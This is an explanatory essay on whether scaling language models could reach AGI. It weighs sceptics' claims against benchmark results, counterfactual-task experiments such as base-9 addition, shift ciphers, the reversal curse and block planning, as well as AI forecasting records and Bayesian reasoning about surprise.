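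The new theorems that language models have proved are stronger evidence against Chomsky and his colleagues. A proof shows why a statement must be true and rules out every exception, which is close to what they meant by explanation. But their point about children still holds, because models still need far more text than a child hears.

### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought people were misjudging AI's abilities. When a person does one thing well, observers can usually guess what else that person can do. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written in the weeks after GPT-4's release, Brooks argued that such guesses fail with AI, whose competence may be extraordinarily narrow.

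He had asked ChatGPT how to make one of his old programs run on a new Apple computer with a different kind of processor. It gave a clear explanation, several paragraphs long, that began by naming the new machine. Everything in it was correct for the old machine and wrong for the new one. A person who could write that explanation would almost certainly have known the difference between the two machines.

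This is a good reason not to infer general ability from a fluent answer or a bar exam score, but it is not evidence that the ability is missing. Brooks went further and wrote that GPT models of any size cannot reason and have no model of the world. His evidence was mostly failures of the older ChatGPT. He also repeated a rumour that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, 571 times as many as GPT-3. The later unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion is about ten times GPT-3's, so the increase he assumed when judging GPT-4 was probably far too large.

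Brooks also argued from history, listing more than twenty earlier technologies, from search algorithms in the 1960s to IBM's Watson, that people had taken as signs that human-level AI was imminent. He admitted that having been right about all of them might have made him cynical about the next one.

He predicted that, up to 2030, any reliable application of GPT models would have to restrict them severely, nobody would build a viable robot that made serious use of them, and successful uses would always have a person in the loop. He also predicted that anything original would come from "some other sort of engine" attached to the model. As of late 2026, AI agents often do a day's programming work without anyone supervising each step. People usually still choose the task and judge the result, so his prediction about a person in the loop holds only loosely.

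Brooks still held his main view in May 2025, when he argued that people wrongly expect language models to manage any white-collar job because people who are good with words usually can (*Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*). METR's figures give some support to this warning, since the tasks a model can complete reliably are much shorter than its best work suggests.

### Bender and Gebru on present harms

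"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, described language models as systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. At the end of March 2023, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training. They argued that the letter drew attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and flooding the internet with synthetic text.

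This is mainly a claim about attention and responsibility, so no improvement in AI can refute it. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety partly answers it. The chapter acknowledges that some people suspect companies of stressing extreme dangers to distract from present ones, but questions whether a company benefits from saying that its product might end humanity. It also says that more capable AI has made present harms much worse, for example by letting romance scammers change their faces during live video calls. About 56% of those who answered the chapter's survey questions wanted more coordination between researchers who study present risks and those who study future ones.

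The phrase "stochastic parrots", however, does imply a limit on what language models can do, and that implication now looks wrong. A system that only recombined familiar phrases would be very unlikely to produce a valid proof of an open problem.

### What a larger pre-training run bought

| Sceptic | What models would fail to do | Late 2026 | What the sceptic thought it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
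| LeCun | Give long, correct answers | They often complete a day's programming work | Planning and a world model |
| LeCun | Understand the physical world from text alone | Hard to test, since leading models also train on images | Experience of a real or simulated world |
| Marcus | Reason reliably and stick to facts | They reason far better but still invent facts | Symbol manipulation |
| Chomsky and colleagues | Explain as well as predict | They have proved new theorems | Learning that seeks explanations from little data |
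| Brooks | Work reliably without a person in the loop | They often do for hours, but people still check the results | Another kind of engine |

Most predictions about what models would fail to do have therefore done poorly. Predictions about what it would take to overcome the models' limits need different evidence. For example, in October 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that the limited reasoning and planning of autoregressive models would "not be fixed by making them bigger and training them on more data".

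OpenAI came close to testing this with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 as its largest model yet. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, said its pre-training used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4's. At launch, OpenAI published figures comparing it with GPT-4o, an updated and cheaper relative of GPT-4, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
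|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

The larger model knew many more facts, as the last row shows, and it also reasoned better. Its score on a mathematics contest was four times as high, which is hard to reconcile with the view that size does nothing for reasoning. But a much smaller model with extensive reinforcement learning did far better at mathematics, so reinforcement learning was a much cheaper way to improve mathematical ability than a larger pre-training run.

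Sinha and colleagues compare two more closely matched models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training V3 further. V3 could not manage even four steps of the adding task in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1 could do over 100. Pre-training can't explain the difference, because both models had the same pre-training. Some of the gain comes from writing out the steps, which also helps models without R1's extra training.

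Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which LeCun's defender in the forum discussion said was missing. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Some successful attempts contain a wrong turn that the model corrected, so it gets practice that edited text rarely provides.

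Many models can write a short program, run it and use the result, and some can submit a proof to a program that checks every step. Such programs apply explicit rules to variables, which is what Marcus had asked for. In July 2025 he argued that leading models' use of code had vindicated him. He has a fair case that systems combining networks with symbols work better than networks alone. But the network learns when to use these tools and what to write, and giving a model access to a programming language is hardly a fundamental new idea, since such languages have existed for decades.

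### What the AAAI survey measured

AAAI's report included a survey of 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 53% in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

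The sufficiency claim was thus a minority view among the respondents two years after GPT-4. But they were not a random sample of AI researchers, and they could choose which of the report's subjects to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on AI with a body, for example, which would be about 147 people. The 76% may therefore be a percentage of far fewer than 475 people.

AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so many respondents had little experience of what reinforcement learning could add.

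The survey asked about current AI approaches in general, not only language models, but TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. Someone who expected reinforcement learning to reach AGI could have answered "unlikely" to TechSpot's version and "likely" to the broader one.

### Does reinforcement learning count as scaling?

If scaling means only larger pre-training runs, the sceptics were largely right about what would be needed. GPT-4.5 improved on its predecessors, but the biggest gains in mathematics and programming came with a different kind of training. Some people already expected this in 2023. That December, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that nearly everyone, including Sam Altman and LeCun, agreed that the language models of the time were not a path to superintelligence. Howard named planning as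 the missing piece.

If scaling means using more computing power on any existing method, the sceptics' case is much weaker. Reinforcement learning is decades old, DeepMind used it for AlphaGo in 2016, and OpenAI had already used a version of it on GPT-4. Reasoning models are still autoregressive, the design LeCun called doomed. They became good at mathematics without his proposed world model or a built-in system of symbols.

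But if people use the broader meaning of "scaling" to include every addition once it works, no result could ever show that scaling was insufficient. A fairer test is to ask what existed in March 2023. Reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought prompting both existed, but nobody had shown publicly that combining them on a large scale would produce such large gains in reasoning. The combination was therefore an important discovery about existing methods, but a smaller advance than the fundamental new idea that LeCun expected.

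Sutskever, once among the strongest believers in scaling, now doubts that it is enough. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He did not believe that making current systems a hundred times larger would transform everything, and he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He included reinforcement learning in this criticism, so his doubts apply even to the broader meaning of scaling.

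TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* describes how LeCun acted on his doubts by founding AMI, a company that develops world models trained on video and other sensory data. If AMI's systems learn from far less data than language models, or handle the physical world much better, that would be better evidence for his position than the error formula.

Reinforcement learning may not keep delivering gains at the same pace. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but they can't do so once it uses a large part. The method also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. A company's strategy or a patient's treatment may take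 months or years to judge, so a model would get far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

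## What did experiments on GPT-4's weaknesses find?

Sceptics had argued, mostly from theory, that language models repeat familiar patterns where people would apply a general method. In 2023 several research teams tested this on GPT-4 by changing one detail in tasks that models handled fairly well, and accuracy usually fell sharply. Reasoning models have since eliminated most of that drop on the original tests, but some of the weaknesses have reappeared on harder or newly written ones.

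### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models eleven familiar tasks and then the same tasks under changed rules. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers, first in base 10 and then in other bases. In base 10 a column is full when it reaches ten. In base 9 the digits run only from 0 to 8, and a column is full when it reaches nine. Here is 47 + 25 in both:

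1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 makes twelve. In base 10 that is one ten and two left over, so write 2 and carry 1. In base 9 it is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 4 + 2 and the carried 1 make 7 in either base.
3. The answer is 72 in base 10 and 73 in base 9.

To add in base nine, someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the procedure, from ten to nine. A system that has merely stored "47 + 25 = 72" will answer 72 in both base ten and base nine. Some sums can't be used to tell the two apart. For example, 31 + 24 is 55 in either base, because no column reaches nine.

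When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer addition problems directly, it got every base-10 sum right but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums. Telling it to think step by step raised the base-9 score to 38.6%. GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, though. When the researchers checked that it had understood the instruction by asking which number comes next in base 9 (after 28 comes 30), it was right 90% of the time.

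GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common a number base is than on how close it is to ten. It scored 82.3% and 63.0% in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to ten but are rarely used, and it scored 23.4% and 38.4% in them. This pattern looks like memorisation, but GPT-4's base-9 score rose to 88.4% when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. The examples did not change the model's parameters, so it must already have been able to follow the procedure when shown examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

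They also tested GPT-3.5, which gives some idea of what a more powerful model changed. These are the scores with step-by-step prompting:

| Task | Changed rule | GPT-3.5, usual and changed | GPT-4, usual and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 99.0%, 9.8% | 98.2%, 38.6% |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 54.0%, 10.6% | 73.5%, 24.8% |
| Draw conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 65.4%, 42.0% | 98.8%, 82.7% |
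| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 60.2%, 48.9% | 87.8%, 53.6% |
| Place objects using compass directions | The map is turned by 180 degrees | 82.0%, 29.0% | 98.0%, 9.0% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the changed version of the first four tasks, so some of its improvement carried over to unfamiliar rules. In chess, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4 beat guessing by 28 points under the ordinary rules but by almost nothing on the variant. It did worse than GPT-3.5 when the map was turned round.

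Some of the changed tasks may be inherently harder. A musician asked for a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which is an extra step. This objection barely applies to the base-9 result, because the procedure has the same steps in base 9 and base 10.

Researchers still use sums like these, for example in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), but nobody seems to have re-run all eleven tasks on reasoning models. A model that can prove new theorems, or write and run a short program, can very probably add in base 9. There is better evidence about what happened to a similar weakness in decoding messages.

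### Codes with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where likelihood should not matter.

One test used the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The method is the same for every shift, yet GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and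 under 3% on each of the other 22.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the message. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% of sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes often replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, so that "a bridge of their owl" came out as "a bridge of their own". With a shift of 10, its output was sometimes unrelated to the message, and was once the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

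McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the code, and the second is how common that answer is as English. Suppose a model has decoded the letters imperfectly, and they seem to fit "owl" ten times better than "own". If "own" is a thousand times more common than "owl" after "of their", the model will still give "own" 100 times the probability of "owl". How common the word is stops affecting the answer only when the decoding leaves no doubt about the letters.

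Another test weakens the case that GPT-4 did worse on rare versions of tasks because they were harder. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. With numbers, where both orders are common, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

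The study compared GPT-4's accuracy on different tasks and did not claim that language models were incapable of any of them. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's decoding scores, but it still did best on the common shifts. It also assessed its own weaknesses poorly. When asked how hard it had found fifteen questions that it had just answered wrongly, it rated each one 1 out of 10 for difficulty.

A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly closed (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters. For o1 the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

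o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had shrunk, but it reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting a list in which every word began with "i".

Reinforcement learning probably contributed more to this than model size, since OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason in steps. A test of GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4 but lacked that training, also supports this explanation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o decoded the first, second and third letters of a message equally well only when the message was in English words and each letter had been shifted three places in the alphabet. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in Caesar's cipher, which uses that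 shift.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in a controlled experiment that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". They also introduced the example that Marcus later cited, of models that could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son.

With real celebrities, a model may do better in one direction just because more web pages state the fact in that direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the team avoided this problem by inventing people. GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random to produce facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained models further on these sentences, then gave the description and asked for the name. The models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

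This is strong evidence about how models stored facts, because the invented people could not have appeared anywhere else in the training data. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. A model that has the sentence in its prompt can usually answer the question in either direction, so the problem lies in recalling the fact from its parameters.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persisted even with trillions of tokens of training data. A few facts appear online thousands of times in many wordings, but most appear rarely and may only ever appear in one order. The team, at Meta, got much better results by using each training text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact.

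Other changes to training helped. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Meta's Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. After training on facts in one order, GLM scored about 80% when tested in the reverse order, and Llama scored 0%. Training Llama on the new facts in a different way raised its score by about 70 points.

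Of the weaknesses found in 2023, the reversal curse best fits the sceptics' view of scaling, because a larger pre-training run of the same kind would still present most rare facts in only one order. But reversing some of the training text was enough to fix it, which is a much smaller change than the fundamental new idea LeCun thought was missing.

### Planning with blocks

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could plan, using an old AI exercise in which a robot hand rearranges coloured blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of such problems, gives the rules in plain English. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

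In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved the yellow block and then the red block to the table, then put the orange block on the red one. The plan works, but moving the red block was unnecessary, and a person looking at the blocks would probably have left it where it was.

GPT-4 often failed to produce a valid plan, but a valid plan alone would not have shown that it was planning, because a model might succeed by imitating the many texts about stacking things in its training data. Researchers therefore also use a disguised version of the test, which replaces the names of actions and objects with unrelated words. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program, which searches through permitted actions without knowing what their names mean, has no more trouble with the disguised version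 than with the original.

Ordinary language models struggled badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4 without extensive reasoning training, solved 20 tasks in their normal wording and none when the wording was disguised. Twenty successes is a small number, but the fall to zero still suggests that the model relied heavily on what the words meant.

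Reasoning models do far better. PlanBench's problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the newer study used up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. On two of that study's problem types, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all matched or beat every conventional planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% without help on four sets of PlanBench problems, including disguised ones.

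The same paper found that GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, although it solved every problem in three of the four sets when it worked in a system that wrote the problem in a formal planning language. Both models are autoregressive, so Gemini-3-flash's results rule out a general limit of language models on problems of this size, which tests of GPT-5.4 alone might have suggested.

### Puzzles about simple concepts

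The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by a group that included the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, introduced an easier set to test whether machines understand simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". It has 30 puzzles on each of 16 concepts. Someone who understands a concept should solve most of its puzzles, however different they look.

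GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts and 33% on the other, while people scored far higher. In response to the complaint that the prompt had been too brief, the group gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). GPT-4 still scored well below people.

Reasoning models have caught up on this measure. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, while people had solved 73%. When o3 received pictures, as the people had, it solved 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could also run programs.

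The researchers also asked each model to state its rule. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number standing for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's. The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers could not classify another 19% of the people's rules. If none of those were the intended rules, the human figure would be 26%.

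Two studies from late 2026 tested models on new material. In one, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts as the old ones. Eight downloadable reasoning models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Some models may have trained on the old puzzles, which have been public since 2023, but the new ones may also be harder, particularly those that involve counting.

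Each new puzzle had ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of all the grids right but solved all ten for only 23% of the puzzles. If each grid had independently had a 63% chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). It therefore seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and something less reliable for many others.

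In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use a rule in five ways: write it as a program, recognise examples of it, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer. On public ARC puzzles, the three proprietary models gave the right answer 84% to 89% of the time, but the five models passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 unpublished puzzles, the five models passed all five checks on 1% to 8%.

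A model that passed each of the five checks 60% of the time, independently, would pass all five in a row only 8% of the time (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08), so the low scores on unpublished puzzles are compatible with moderate success at each check. Most of the models also ran with a low limit on how long they could reason. There is no human score for comparison, because the team asked colleagues only to solve the unpublished puzzles in the ordinary way, to confirm that they were solvable.

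### People also do worse on unfamiliar versions

Few people could add in base 9 as quickly or accurately as in base 10. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that people, too, do better on tasks they have practised, and that they correct unlikely sentences without noticing. For example, many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" take it to mean that the daughter got the candle. A drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar version of a task therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks a general method.

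Wu and colleagues replied that people can adapt, even if they need time to do so. That is plausible, but neither they nor McCoy and colleagues gave people the same problems. Their reply also affects which GPT-4 score is fairest. If people may have time and paper, GPT-4 should at least be allowed to write out its steps, which raises its base-9 score from 23% to 39%. If people may also have a lesson first, the fairest score is the 88% that GPT-4 reached with 16 worked examples. That is still 11 points below its base-10 score, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline result.

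The argument is weaker for ConceptARC, where people did take the test and performed much better than GPT-4, even though the puzzles were new to them.

### What would count as evidence about scaling?

A failure by GPT-4 shows what one model could not do in 2023. To show that scaling cannot reach AGI, a researcher would need to find a weakness that remains as models grow. That requires testing a series of models that differ only in scale on problems written after they were trained.

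Suppose the first two models in such a series scored 10% and 39% on sums in an unfamiliar base, roughly as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. If the next two scored 65% and 85%, the weakness would be disappearing, which would support the sufficiency claim. If they scored 43% and 44% while people with the same instructions and enough time scored 95%, the result would count against the claim. The evidence against it would be stronger if reinforcement learning and other known methods did not help either. The 2023 studies mostly compared two models, too few to distinguish these outcomes, and OpenAI had changed more than scale between the two.

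Mondorf and colleagues' results come closer, because they include models of different sizes from the same family. The larger models were clearly better at new puzzles, which they had not seen before. Qwen3.5 scored 33% with 9 billion parameters and 63% with 27 billion, and OpenAI's downloadable model scored 28% with 20 billion and 45% with 120 billion. But an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored only 10.5%, so whatever the developers changed between generations mattered more than a modest difference in size.

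The same study gives a reason to doubt that a high score always means general ability. The researchers trained a tiny model, with 18 million parameters, only on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples of each puzzle it got 18% of the test grids right, and with 24 it got 77%, more than any of the large models. A company could likewise remove a known weakness by training its model on thousands of similar problems, and the model might then pass the test without being any better at unfamiliar tasks.

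## How much of the shift came from GPT-4's abilities and how much from surprise?

Experiments can measure what GPT-4 could do, but how much it should have changed someone's mind also depends on what they had expected. Few people wrote down their expectations. Among those who did, the largest surprise came from Minerva, Google's mathematics model, in June 2022, more than eight months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Some forecasters who had taken Minerva into account found GPT-4's best-known benchmark score unremarkable.

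### Benchmark forecasts and results

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants forecast the best AI scores on several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH. The best scores were 68% and 50%. According to Cotra, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did.

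The MATH result depended partly on lucky timing. Google published Minerva on 29 June, one day before the deadline. If it had waited two days, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The starting point was also artificially low, because the 7% came from a version of GPT-2, and the benchmark's creators had not given any larger model the same extra training. The jump to 50% therefore reflected several years of growth in models rather than one.

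MATH may also have been easier than it looked. Matthew Barnett, who made the exam bet with Bryan Caplan, wrote in a comment on Cotra's essay that many of the problems, perhaps most, were routine applications of a formula. The students who provided the human scores had one hour to solve 20 problems by hand.

Two benchmarks are a small sample. Steinhardt's contest also included two computer vision benchmarks, and progress was slightly faster than expected on one and slightly slower on the other. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts had found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The large forecasting errors of 2022 were in language and mathematics,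 where GPT-4 later impressed people.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared them with the results.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Mid-2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| July 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
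| July 2022 | Steinhardt | MMLU, June 2023 | Result at his 66th percentile | 86.4% |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | MATH, June 2023 | Result at his 41st percentile | 69.6% |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had given a 34% chance to a score at least that high, so the result was hardly a surprise to him. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, and the score fell far outside the range its forecasters considered plausible. One Hypermind participant skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

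Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also started too low. In their first forecasts, in mid-2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts later that year, after Minerva, but Steinhardt still judged them too pessimistic. The tournament's AI experts did better, and he suspected that some of them had already heard about Minerva.

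The most direct test of surprise is a forecast of GPT-4 itself. A month before the release, Stephen McAleese estimated how much computing power OpenAI had used, calculated the loss from published scaling laws, and converted it into a predicted MMLU score of 79.4% by assuming a linear relationship between the two. McAleese's *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* (2023) called the forecast fairly accurate because it was only 8% below the actual score of 86.4%. A commenter objected that error rates are a better measure near the top of a scale. The predicted error rate was 20.6%, about 50% higher than GPT-4's actual rate of 13.6%.

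The commenter's measure is more informative, because the last few errors on a test are usually the hardest to remove. But McAleese had assumed only a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-4, so part of the forecast's error came from underestimating how much OpenAI would use rather than from misjudging what scaling achieves.

### Tasks that researchers thought were years away

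Benchmarks measure exam skills, but AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey also asked researchers about ordinary tasks. They expected it to take years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer easily searchable but open-ended questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that within months of the survey, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both. Most of these researchers had evidently not drawn the same lesson as Steinhardt from that summer's results.

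Researchers' forecasts had been closer in the 2016 version of the survey. Alexander checked its 32 milestones and concluded that the forecasts had been "just right" overall, though errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The experts had expected faster progress in games and robotics than there was, and slower progress in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write Python code for standard sorting algorithms in about 2026, and it could do so in 2021.

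Deciding whether AI has met a milestone also takes judgement. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* changed two verdicts after readers objected, which slightly weakened the case that the experts were accurate. One reader pointed out that ChatGPT's abilities were among the things the experts had got right. The survey record therefore supports the claim that language models surprised researchers in 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't show that researchers always underestimate AI.

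In the same surveys, the researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between mid-2022 and October 2023. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If particular new abilities of GPT-4 had persuaded the researchers, the task forecasts should have moved more.

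This is partly because the researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room to shorten those forecasts. They may also have reasoned that the last steps to AGI would come faster, without changing their view of the first ones. Still, the gap suggests that many of them had a general sense that AI was advancing quickly but had not worked out what it would do next. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, they still thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

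### How surprising evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim S after somebody observes a result E:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

Here P(S) is the probability of the claim beforehand, P(E | S) is how probable the result was if the claim is true, and P(E | not S) is how probable it was if the claim is false. Let S be the sufficiency claim, that scaling existing methods would reach AGI, and suppose that someone begins by giving it a 20% chance. Three imaginary results show what can happen:

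| Probability of the result if scaling is sufficient | If it is not | Overall probability of the result | New probability that scaling is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 28% | 43% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

In the top row, the two products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the new probability is 0.12 / 0.28, or 43%. The third column measures surprise, since a result is more surprising the less probable a person thought it was. The change in belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the first column divided by the second. The result with an overall probability of 5% is by far the most surprising, but it doesn't change the belief because it was equally improbable whether the belief was true or false.

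Someone who said in 2023, "I never expected this, so scaling must be enough," had left out a step. They also needed to ask how probable GPT-4 would have been if scaling was *not* enough. The answer depends on which alternative they had in mind. Before GPT-4, some sceptics expected bigger models to be barely better than GPT-3, while LeCun thought scaling was useful but that AGI needed other things as well. With invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

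| View | Before GPT-4 | Chance of a model as good as GPT-4 on this view | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is sufficient for AGI | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Scaling will bring large gains, but AGI needs more | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| Larger models will be little better than GPT-3 | 30% | 5% | 3% |

GPT-4 nearly eliminates the bottom view, which loses 27 percentage points. Of these, 17 go to the view that AGI needs more than scaling and 10 to the sufficiency claim. A person with these beliefs should feel that they had badly underestimated language models, but still think scaling is probably not enough. The exact figures don't matter much, as long as GPT-4 was nearly as probable under LeCun's view as under the sufficiency claim.

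People can also update too far by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose GPT-4 justifies a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves someone's probability from 20% to 43%. They then hear that GPT-4 changed a respected colleague's mind, treat this as new evidence of the same strength, and reach 69%. The second update is a mistake if the colleague knew nothing they didn't. The colleague may have tested GPT-4 more thoroughly or understood it better, so the news can justify a further update, but by much less than a factor of 3.

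### The level, the speed and the cause of the gains

GPT-4 provided evidence about the level AI had reached, the speed of progress and the cause of the improvement. The level, such as GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, bears on how much remains to be done. GPT-3 had scored 44% on the same test less than three years before GPT-4's release, and that speed bears on how soon the rest might follow. Only the cause bears directly on whether scaling is sufficient, and it could have been more computing power, better data, a new training method or some mixture of these.

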